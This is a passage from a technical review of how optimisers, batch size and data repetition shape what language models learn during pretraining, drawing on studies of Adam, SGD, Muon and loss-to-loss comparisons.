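In later experiments on larger language models, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, continued training from checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They tried various batch sizes, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest that, after 2 billion tokens, kept the loss within 0.01 of that from smaller batches. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model,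 doubling the batch size twice during training, and it reached a slightly lower loss than the original model in 43 per cent fewer steps.

*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compared batch sizes at an equal number of tokens, using each token at most once. The table gives the validation losses.

| Model | Small batch | Large batch | Growing batch |
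|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 |
| 600 million | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 |

At 1 billion parameters, the small-batch run took 32 times as many steps as the large-batch run and still ended with a slightly higher loss, even though Fazla and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for small batches. This fits the view that small-batch noise has no special benefit in a single pass over the data. But neither study repeats the comparison of predicted probabilities, so the most direct evidence for the golden path still comes from a small language model and an image classifier.

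### Adam with one example per step

When Adam trains repeatedly on separable data, small batches can change the solution it selects. Baek and colleagues show this with four examples, all with label +1:

$$(1,1,1,1), \quad (2,2,2,-2), \quad (3,3,-3,-3), \quad (4,-4,4,-4)$$

Full-batch Adam maximises the max-norm margin, as in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. Here, the maximising directions are (1, 1, a, 1 − a) with a between 0.875 and 1. With one example per step, Adam provably converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction, which is (19, 13, 11, 5). On the new input (1, −1.2, 0, 0), the full-batch directions all give a score of −0.2 and the one-example direction gives 3.4, so the predicted labels differ.

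The cause is the denominator in Adam's update, the square root of an average of squared gradients. At zero weights with the exponential loss, each example pulls the weights along its own input vector, and the average pull is (2.5, 0.5, 1, −2). Full-batch Adam squares this average, so the division leaves only the signs, (1, 1, 1, −1). With one example per step, Adam squares each pull before averaging. The entries of each example are all equal in size, so the average square is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/4 = 7.5 in every coordinate. Dividing by √7.5 gives (0.91, 0.18, 0.37, −0.73), which still points along the gradient. The rescaling that normally sets Adam apart from gradient descent has no effect on these data. (This ignores the extra weight that Adam gives to recent examples.)

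The average of the squared gradients equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance between batches, so Adam resembles sign descent only when that variance is small compared with the squared average gradient. Larger batches reduce the variance. When Baek and colleagues raised the batch size from one to ten on ten random points in 50 dimensions, the solution moved towards the max-norm solution.

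The limit also depends on the dataset. On the four points (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 2, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 8), Adam with one example per step converged to the max-norm solution. On the random points, it converged to a direction that maximises neither margin. Baek and colleagues can predict that direction by solving another margin problem, whose norm depends on the support vectors. Their general analysis assumes that β₂, the coefficient for averaging squared gradients, is close to 1.

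Signum (sign descent with momentum) averages the gradients and then takes the sign of the average. If its momentum coefficient β is close enough to 1, the average covers the whole dataset, and Signum comes as close as desired to the largest max-norm margin at any batch size. But the proof requires 1 − β to shrink with the square of the number of batches per pass. For a pass of 447,000 batches, as in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 1 − β would have to be around 10⁻¹² or less. In their main experiments, Baek and colleagues used β = 0.99 on ten examples.

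All these results still assume separable data and repeated passes, so we can't use them to predict where a pretraining run ends up. But they do show that we need to check whether AdamW behaves like sign descent before treating it that way. To check, we can divide the square of Adam's averaged gradient by its average squared gradient for each weight. This ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady gradient and averages about 0.05 for pure noise when β₁ is 0.9.

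*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that gradient descent with carefully tuned momentum and clipping is competitive with Adam on GPT-2-sized language models when batches are small. Baek and colleagues suggest that the loss of Adam's usual bias might also explain why its advantage shrinks in small batches, though their proofs cover linear models.

### When no penalty explains the result

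A common explanation for why stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small batches) works is that it behaves as if the training loss included a hidden penalty, for example on the length of the weights. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, constructed problems in which a single pass of SGD over the data works but no such penalty can explain why.

In one of them, each example has a sign y, which is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and a random vector x of zeros and ones. The loss on an example is y times the distance between w and a target w*, counting only the coordinates where x is 1. When y = −1, the loss falls as w moves away from the target. Because positive examples are more common, the population loss is convex and has its minimum at w*.

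A finite sample can differ greatly from the population. With 10 examples and 1,024 coordinates, there is a 63 per cent chance that some coordinate of x is 1 on exactly the examples with y = −1. Raising the weight on that coordinate by a large amount R lowers the training loss by about 0.4R but raises the population loss by about 0.1R. The training loss therefore has no minimum. A penalty strong enough to keep this weight small also pulls the other weights away from w*.

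Kale and colleagues prove that every penalty chosen in advance fails on some problem of this kind, even if its strength can depend on the sample. The excess loss stays above a fixed constant no matter how many examples there are. A single pass of SGD over n examples reduces the excess loss to about 1/√n, because the population loss is convex and the gradient from each new example equals the population gradient on average. The proof does not rule out penalties that depend on the sample in arbitrary ways, since one could design such a penalty to reproduce any algorithm.

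Full-batch gradient descent can also do worse than a single pass of SGD. Kale and colleagues prove that, on another problem with n training examples, the excess loss of full-batch gradient descent is at least about n^(−5/12), whatever the step size and number of steps. For a trillion examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁶ for one pass of SGD. On yet another problem, k passes of SGD over n examples do as well as one pass over kn fresh ones.

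These problems are artificial. The main construction needs exponentially more coordinates than examples, although a variant needs only about as many coordinates as examples. Kale and colleagues extend the result to a two-layer ReLU network with a restricted first layer, but they say it would be a stretch to claim that practical networks look like their constructions. The useful principle for language models is that, in a single pass, good performance on new data does not have to come from a preference among solutions that fit the old data.

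### How much pretraining repeats its data

Training sets are growing faster than the supply of public text, so developers increasingly repeat data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the effect in models of 23 to 361 million parameters, trained for up to 16 passes. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four to five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

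Compared with a run on the same number of fresh tokens, repetition raised the loss by about

$$0.0203\,z^{1.07} \ \text{bits per byte}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. So z is the number of extra passes divided by the unique tokens per parameter. For 16 passes over 500 million tokens with 425 million parameters, z is about 12.8 and the formula gives 0.31. For seven passes over 850 billion tokens with 7 billion parameters, which is close to the size of the smaller *Olmo 3* run, z is about 0.05 and the formula gives 0.0008. That second case is far outside the tested range, but it suggests that a large corpus can repeat several times with little effect on the loss.

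The timing of repetition also affects the loss. When Chai and Xiong trained on each part of the data several times in a row before moving to the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than in runs with the same number of tokens. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models benefit from repeated data for longer. For linear regression, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses how many fresh examples several passes are worth, and its title states the main conclusion.

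A run can also use some sources once and repeat others. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce, repeated text and abundant general text. In one setting, they trained a 143-million-parameter model on 50 million German tokens, repeated many times and mixed with English. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues say in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that even careful deduplication leaves some repetition in a corpus. They found that repeating a subset hurts most at an intermediate number of repeats.

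### Which theorems repetition makes relevant again

Once a model returns to the same text, the training loss and the population loss begin to differ, and results about fixed datasets may apply again. The most relevant are those on early stopping. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher held-out loss than a single pass over the same unique tokens. In these runs, the extra passes made the model worse overall, as in the logistic-regression results of Wu, Bartlett and colleagues. The finding that small-batch noise can improve the final model also comes from repeated training.

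A second pass over the data is far from enough for the max-margin theorems to apply. The model must also have room to store the repeated text, and its loss must fall close to zero. The German example meets the first condition, since at the earlier estimates of 2.4 bits per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, the German text needs about 120 million bits and the model can hold about 515 million. But the English text keeps the total loss high and the gradients large, so the weights never reach the stage at which only the worst-fitted German tokens matter. The theorems' conclusion therefore does not describe the run, even if the model has memorised the German text.

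Anyone checking a real run should therefore count each source's unique tokens and how many times the source is repeated, then make the earlier comparison between seen and unseen text separately for each source. An average over the whole corpus can hide a small source that the model has memorized.

Repetition can also affect learning long before a model fits its data. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a task where the label is the product of 6 out of 20 inputs, each 1 or −1. Full-batch gradient descent learned the rule in 1,500 steps from 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps when it used all 1,048,576 possible examples. Each step on the smaller set also processed 64 times fewer examples, so learning the rule took over 80 times less computation.

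Batch noise cannot be the reason, because both runs used their full dataset at every step. Liu and colleagues attribute the speed-up to chance correlations in the small sample, which make the output layer grow faster, and its larger weights give the first layer larger gradients. As evidence, they found that starting on a small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, and that choosing better initial weights or learning rates for each layer could remove the gap. This bias concerns the relative size of the layers early in training, which the max-margin theorems do not cover.

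Liu and colleagues do not expect to see the effect directly in many real text corpora, which contain many near-duplicates and lack the clear structure of these puzzles. They think it is more likely in formal reasoning. Consistent with this, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage for repetition when fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning.

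## Look at what is learned first, not at the limit

Claims about the order in which a model learns things are more useful than theorems about a limit for studying effects that appear early in training, such as the speed-up from repeated data. For example, saved checkpoints are enough to test whether a model learns word frequencies before it learns which words follow each other. This test works at any loss and doesn't require the weights to grow forever or settle into a fixed direction.

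### Two directions with different variances

The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss. It predicts a number from w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the true value of both weights is 1. The inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, and their variances are 1 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂. The mean loss is then

$$L = \tfrac12\left[(w_1-1)^2 + 0.01\,(w_2-1)^2\right]$$

The gradient for each weight is its error times the variance of its input, so a gradient descent step with step size η multiplies the error by 1 − η × variance. With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.9 for an input with variance 1 and 0.999 for an input with variance 0.01.

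| Steps | Error in w₁ | Error in w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.37 | 0.0007 |

After 50 steps the loss has fallen by 99 per cent, but w₂ has moved only 5 per cent of the way to its true value. The remaining error matters if the data change. If x₂ later had a variance of 1, the 50-step model's loss would be about 0.45.

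Random noise in the labels raises the lowest reachable loss but leaves the average gradient unchanged. So even when the loss cannot approach zero, gradient descent on average still learns x₁ first, whether it repeats a large dataset or uses fresh examples at every step. If the inputs are correlated, the same calculation applies to their principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions of the data.

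### Why depth makes learning stepwise

In the linear model, both errors start shrinking at once. Depth can delay the start. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this for linear networks with two layers of weights and inputs of equal variance in every direction. The network has to learn several input–output patterns, each with a strength s that measures how strongly the input and output correlate. It represents each pattern by a product u = ab, with one factor from each layer. With a suitable unit of time, gradient flow gives

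$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

and, if a and b start equal,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

Each factor multiplies the other's gradient, so both change slowly when both are small. Their product grows exponentially from its small starting value u₀ but stays near zero for a long time. It reaches half of its final value s at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

Suppose two patterns have strengths 1 and 0.5, and both products start at 10⁻⁶. The network has learned half of the stronger pattern at time 6.9 and half of the weaker one at time 13.1. At time 8, it has learned 90 per cent of the stronger pattern and less than 1 per cent of the weaker one, so the loss falls in two separate steps. If both products start at 0.1 instead, the half-way times are 1.1 and 1.4, and the steps merge. With a single layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and both patterns would approach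 their final values at the same relative rate.

The exact solution requires specially aligned starting weights. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximates training from small random weights. It approximated the training of one non-linear network too, though they expected that result to depend on the task.

### Rank growth in transformers

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved a similar result for a simplified transformer. They train only the attention weights and make each attention matrix diagonal, so the output depends on products of two weights, like ab above. If the starting weights have size α, gradient flow goes through stages that each last for a time proportional to log(1/α). The loss barely moves for most of a stage. Then at most one new product becomes large, which raises the rank of one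 head's query–key or value–output product by at most one. (The rank of a matrix is its number of independent directions.)

Language-model training violates most of the theorem's conditions, which include gradient flow and very small starting weights. The theorem also excludes losses with an exponential tail, because the weights may then never settle. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore tested ordinary transformers too, including GPT-2, which they trained with Adam for three passes over a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured how far the attention products had moved from their starting values, using the stable rank of the change:

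$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\text{sum of the squared singular values}}{\text{largest squared singular value}}$$

Singular values of 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 3, while 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.02. In GPT-2, the stable rank of the change rose gradually and stayed low. This supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem's, because a gradual rise does not show that directions are learned one at a time. In image transformers, the pattern was clearer when training started from smaller weights.

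### Word frequencies first, longer contexts later

Evidence about predictions is more direct. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers first use the mean and covariance of the pixels and only later more complex statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same order in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many public checkpoints.

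They generated two kinds of artificial text. In unigram text, each token appears as often as in the training corpus, but the order is random. Bigram text also reproduces how often each token follows another. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on unigram text and then on bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,024, presumably because the models had begun to predict patterns that the artificial text lacks. Later it fell again. In the largest model, this second fall coincided with better predictions towards the end of each sequence, which suggests that the model was inferring the statistics from earlier tokens in the sequence.

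*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended this to 1,418 checkpoints. It compared each model's probabilities with n-gram probabilities, which are the probabilities of a word given the n − 1 words before it. The correlation peaked first for n = 1, then for n = 2, and so on up to n = 5. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues also trained a transformer and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of all these models correlated at 0.93 or higher. Much of the order in which models learn these statistics therefore seems to come from the text rather than the transformer architecture.

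A model can learn individual tokens abruptly even while its overall loss falls smoothly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked individual tokens in held-out text across more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a given token typically stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drop came at a similar time in runs with different random seeds. Many drops came early and progressively fewer came later, and their sum reproduced the smooth overall curve. The drop tended to come earlier for tokens that are predictable from a short context.

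The drops resemble the curves of Saxe and colleagues, but the resemblance does not show that the same mechanism produces them. An intervention by Wang, Yang and colleagues is a stronger sign that the timing matters. They gave more weight to training samples whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen part of the run, and the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

A similar order appears in a much larger model. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines how OLMo-2 32B compares two entities by some quantity, in 18 variants of the task. At the first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, the answers in most variants depended on how often the entities appear in text. Later they depended on the entities' positions in the prompt, and later still on the actual values. Some variants skipped a phase, but the order was largely the same.

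### Spectra that settle early

The relative sizes of a weight matrix's singular values also settle early in training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum to remove the overall scale, then compared the result with the final checkpoint. In the smallest model, these normalized values were nearly final after about 1,000 steps, when the validation loss had fallen from about 10 to 4.0. The matrices themselves were still far from their final values, and later training continued to change their singular vectors.

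This is consistent with the gradual rise in rank, because that rank describes only the change in the matrix since training began, while the spectrum here describes the whole matrix, including its random starting values.

Cosine similarity makes the spectra look more alike than they are, because it is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers in descending order. Even (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.93. The second measurement, the change in the normalised spectrum per step, is more informative. It fell from about 10⁻² at its peak to about 10⁻⁴, but smaller steps also reduce this number. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the spectrum immediately changed less per step, while the loss started falling faster again.

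A settled spectrum does not indicate model quality either. Weight decay and Muon both lowered the final loss, but weight decay made the spectrum change more, while Muon made it change less than Adam did. The theory behind these results covers only one attention layer, full-batch gradient descent and weights that always grow. Its bound on the later, slow fall in the loss also assumes that the model already ranks every correct label first, which pretraining never achieves. The theorem therefore does not yet explain the early settling.

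### A different optimiser can change the order

The learning order in the two-variance example is specific to gradient descent. To apply spectral descent, we give the model two outputs, one that should equal x₁ and one that should equal x₂, so that its weights form a 2 × 2 matrix. With a step size of 0.01, spectral descent raises both diagonal entries by 0.01 per step, so they reach 1 after 100 steps. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 needs about 2,300 steps to bring the entry for the lower-variance input to 0.9. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) proved that spectral descent learns all principal directions at the same speed in linear models whose inputs and labels share those directions.

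Sign descent on the original two-weight model also learns both weights in 100 steps, but only because each direction has its own weight. If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, both weights contribute to both directions. The stronger direction then determines the sign of both gradients, and sign descent learns only that direction for about 70 steps before it starts learning the weaker one.

In classification, rare classes often correspond to weak directions, so learning all directions at equal speed helps with those classes. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained small transformers on TinyStories, and accuracy on both frequent and rare tokens rose faster with Muon than with Adam or SGD. But when they fine-tuned a language model to judge how two sentences relate, Adam did slightly better than Muon on the hardest group of examples.

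Adam can also learn features that SGD neglects. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. Each training image had a coloured patch that identified its class. When they swapped the colours in the test images, accuracy was 66.6 per cent after training with SGD and 86 per cent after training with Adam.

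In another test, each image had a digit above a car or truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit agreed with the label 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the worst group of images was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0 and 84.7 per cent. The SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about vehicles, but its original last layer used almost none of it. A test of what a model has learned should examine its internal representations as well as its answers.

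Learning everything at once can also hurt generalisation. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) trained a linear network to apply one simple rule to seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, using only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both SGD and spectral descent fitted these 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network handled the other 35 correctly. Its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the size of the underlying rule, while the spectral-descent network had memorised the combinations separately. A small transformer showed a similar difference between SGD and Muon.

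These experiments are small and most do not involve language, but they show that changing the optimiser can change what a finite run learns. So if a proof shows that gradient descent learns simple patterns first, its conclusion still needs to be tested with Muon before anyone applies it to a Muon-trained model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Early patterns can fade or take over

What a model learns first may or may not remain at the end of training. The Pythia models partly lost their fit to simple token statistics, and OLMo-2 32B replaced its early reliance on frequency. In other cases, the first pattern prevents the network from using later ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes classifiers trained on data in which several features each predict the label perfectly. Their performance stayed perfect when all the complex features were scrambled, but fell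 to chance when the simplest one was. Once the simplest feature fits every label, learning another does little to reduce the loss. In next-token prediction, word frequencies alone predict text badly, so learning other patterns can reduce the loss more.

A feature can also be "simple" because it has a short description or because it is strong in the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position gave away the label. A single pixel is easier to describe than the shape of a digit, yet the network relied mainly on the shape for much longer when trained with SGD than with Muon. SGD also did better on images without the pixel, but Muon did better once they made the pixel brighter. Which feature the network used under SGD depended more on the feature's strength in the data than on the length of its description.

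The n-gram results suggest that language models learn local patterns before broader ones. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for transformers trained on an artificial language. These models generalised over abstract categories first and learned dependencies between neighbouring items later. The two results use different measures of simplicity, and with enough measures, almost any learning order can seem to run from simple to complex. To make a useful prediction, researchers therefore have to choose a measure, such as input variance or context length, before they look at the checkpoints.

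## Compare models that reach the same loss

Two optimisers may learn patterns in a different order and still produce nearly the same model by the time they reach the same loss. The direct test for implicit bias is therefore to train language models to the same pretraining loss in different ways and compare how they behave on other tasks.

### What has to be equal

Loss is an average, so two models with equal loss can have opposite strengths, as in the earlier example where each model does badly on a different context. Differences in training text could also cause this, so a fair test trains every model on the same data and measures loss on the same held-out text.

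The learning-rate schedule also matters, because loss falls quickly when the rate decays. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers separately and found that the loss curves can cross several times during the decay. They recommend comparing only finished runs.

Many comparisons fix the training budget instead of the loss. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 models pretrained with Muon were more robust to misspelt text than Adam-trained ones and had lower perplexity after fine-tuning. But Muon usually reaches a lower loss on the same budget, which could explain both results. For a one-layer classifier, Ruan and colleagues prove that Muon has a larger average margin than Adam whenever their losses are equal, but they have no such result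 for transformers.

Losses never match exactly, so we need to know how much a small gap affects benchmark scores. In *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 3 billion parameters had a loss 0.029 nats lower when trained with Muon than with AdamW, and its average benchmark accuracy was 2.3 points higher. At that rate, a gap of 0.01 nats corresponds to about 0.8 points, so a half-point advantage for a model whose loss is 0.01 nats lower is not evidence of implicit bias. Benchmark scores are also noisy, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists prompt formatting, decoding settings and test questions in the training data as further sources of error.

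### Three routes to one loss

Earlier studies had compared different architectures at equal loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked whether the training procedure alone makes a difference. They trained masked language models, which predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

Three of their datasets came from known generators: a probabilistic grammar, a hidden Markov model and a small language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. They could therefore compute the true probabilities and, from those, the entropy floor, which was 3.196 for the grammar. Many of the models reached a loss within about 0.01 of that floor. In the downstream tasks on grammar text, a classifier had to identify the grammar symbol that generated a stretch of the sentence. For most of their evaluations, they used linear probing, which means they froze the model and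 trained only a linear classifier on its internal representations.

They produced models with equal loss in three ways:

- **Longer training.** After the loss had levelled off, further training with SGD raised accuracy by 1.6 points on grammar text and by 4.0 points on text from the hidden Markov model.
- **Larger models.** At almost the same loss, scaling up raised probe accuracy by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three artificial datasets. A large network can copy a small one exactly, so training must have favoured other solutions.
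- **Different training methods.** On grammar text, one model had an extra objective that deliberately damaged its downstream performance. On a collection of books, they removed dropout (randomly switching off units) and weight decay, then added sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which explicitly favours flat solutions.

The table shows results for the third route. The accuracy figures for each dataset come from one task. For the books, that task is RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

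| Training | Pretraining loss | Accuracy (%) | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, AdamW | 3.204 | 55.7 | 8.0 |
| Grammar, damaging objective | 3.206 | 50.2 | 19.3 |
| Books, dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 62.9 | 24.6 |
| Books, neither | 1.85 | 60.2 | 34.9 |
| Books, neither, plus SAM | 1.89 | 62.5 | 22.2 |

The damaging objective shows that models with equal loss can differ, but nobody would train a model that way. The book results are closer to normal practice, and their differences are small. RTE's usual validation set has only 277 examples, so a difference of 2.7 points is seven or eight answers.

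The last column measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which, unlike sharpness, adds up the curvature in all directions. Among grammar models with nearly equal losses, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size grew from 9 million to 950 million parameters, and accuracy on another task rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. To compare models of different sizes, Liu and colleagues treated each small model as a large one with duplicated weights.

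### Why gradient noise favours flat minima

When a model predicts the true probabilities, the average squared slope of its log-probability equals the curvature of its loss. Suppose a model with one logit correctly gives token A a probability of 3/4 and token B a probability of 1/4. The log-probability has a slope of 1/4 when A occurs and −3/4 when B occurs. The average squared slope is ¾ × (¼)² + ¼ × (¾)² = 3/16, which is also the curvature of the loss. With many weights, the covariance of the gradient noise likewise equals the Hessian.

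The noise is therefore strongest in the most curved directions. If the gradient in x has noise variance c in the earlier valley ½cx², and the step size η is small, the noise keeps the average of x² at about η/2. The gradient in c is x²/2, so c falls by about η²/4 per step. With η = 0.001 and one example per step, lowering c by 1 takes about four million steps.

Liu and colleagues prove the general version for SGD that starts on a surface Γ of global minima:

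$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{1}{4B}\,\nabla_\Gamma\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2 L(\theta), \qquad t = \eta^2 \times \text{number of steps}$$

Here B is the batch size and ∇_Γ is the gradient along the surface. The weights drift towards minima with a smaller trace, and larger batches slow the drift. The same reasoning applies to next-token prediction, but current pretraining meets only some of the theorem's conditions.

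| Condition | Does pretraining meet it? |
|---|---|
| Fresh examples at every step | Nearly, in a single pass |
| Noise that persists at the minimum | Yes, because text has an entropy floor |
| Weights already at a global minimum | No, the loss is still above the floor |
| Minima that form a smooth surface | Unknown |
| Plain SGD | No, developers use AdamW or Muon |
| Infinitely small steps | No |

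The theorem therefore describes a stage that pretraining does not reach. The experiments also kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, while production runs lower it. A preference for flatness might still appear earlier in training and with other optimisers, but experiments would have to show this.

### A language of brackets

Liu and colleagues also prove, for one artificial language, that the flattest solution is the one useful for the downstream task. Each sentence contains equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model has to recover one hidden bracket. It can do this by counting the visible brackets, which takes two neurons, or by fitting the sentences with many random features. Both methods give zero loss. The downstream task is to compute the difference between the two counts in random strings, where the difference can be much larger than 1.

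The theorem covers a one-layer transformer with squared loss. If the flattest solution with zero pretraining loss is given a new output layer fitted to n downstream examples, the resulting model makes no errors on the downstream task with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 99.9 per cent for ten examples.

The counting solution is flatter because its neurons do not cancel each other. Suppose a neuron has an input of length 1, activation a and output weight u. It contributes ua to the output and a² + u² to the curvature, and a² + u² is at least 2|ua|. One neuron that contributes 1 to the output can have a curvature of 2. Two neurons that contribute 5 and −4 give the same output but have a curvature of at least 18. The random-feature solution relies on such cancellation. The proof shows that the flattest solution would transfer, but not that training finds it.

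### Plotting one loss against another

Loss-to-loss studies run the equal-loss test on many checkpoints at once. They plot each model's loss on general text against its loss on a downstream task, usually the loss on the correct answer given the question. If two training methods produce points on the same curve, then pretraining loss predicts the downstream loss equally well for both. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, fitted such curves to more than 6,000 checkpoints, using the form

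$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where the two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. They then changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the points moved to a new curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokeniser or architecture usually moved it only slightly, and changing model size, context length or optimiser settings had almost no effect. The table compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has no attention. Each model has about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens.

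| Training data | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Two Mamba models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, differ by 0.02 in loss on general text but by 0.87 on the test tasks. Architecture makes a much smaller difference, though it may still have some effect. When both are trained on FineWeb-Edu, Llama has a lower loss than Mamba on general text but does 0.16 worse on the tasks. A pair of smaller models shows a similar gap.

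The evidence on optimisers is narrower than the conclusion. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried two settings each for AdamW's schedule, learning rate and weight decay. They excluded the runs with plain Adam because most did not converge, and they did not test Muon. They also say that a different training method could move the curve, and cite gradually adding layers during training as one that does.

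### Matched losses in larger models

Chen and colleagues designed Nexus to find better solutions at the same loss. For each update, Nexus copies the model, takes a small step on the copy for each of several mini-batches in turn, and passes the total displacement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. Because every step after the first starts from slightly shifted weights, the update includes, on average, a push towards weights at which different batches have similar gradients. The table compares 3-billion-parameter models under two learning-rate schedules. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

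| Schedule | Method | Pretraining loss | Average downstream loss | GSM8K (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, then decay | AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 44 | 37.1 |
| Constant, then decay | Nexus | 1.602 | 1.601 | 59 | 40.3 |
| Cosine | AdamW | 1.526 | 1.572 | 60 | 41.0 |
| Cosine | Nexus | 1.528 | 1.541 | 59 | 43.4 |

The improvement in average downstream loss, about 0.03 under both schedules, is better evidence than the more striking 15-point gain on GSM8K, which disappears under the cosine schedule. In a separate sweep, making the push ten times stronger raised average accuracy from 38.2 to 40.2 per cent. Pretraining loss rose slightly, from 1.598 to 1.602, so it cannot explain the higher accuracy.

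These results are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, because a shift of 0.03 would be hard to see on a plot where changing the data moves the curve by 0.87. But Nexus is designed to change the update, so its success is weak evidence about the biases of ordinary optimisers. When Chen and colleagues plotted downstream loss against pretraining loss for AdamW and Muon, the two curves almost completely overlapped. Muon's benchmark gains in these runs therefore came from its lower loss. Wen and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 193 billion tokens and found that Muon had a slightly lower pretraining loss than AdamW but no downstream gain, with an average accuracy of 66.98 per cent compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

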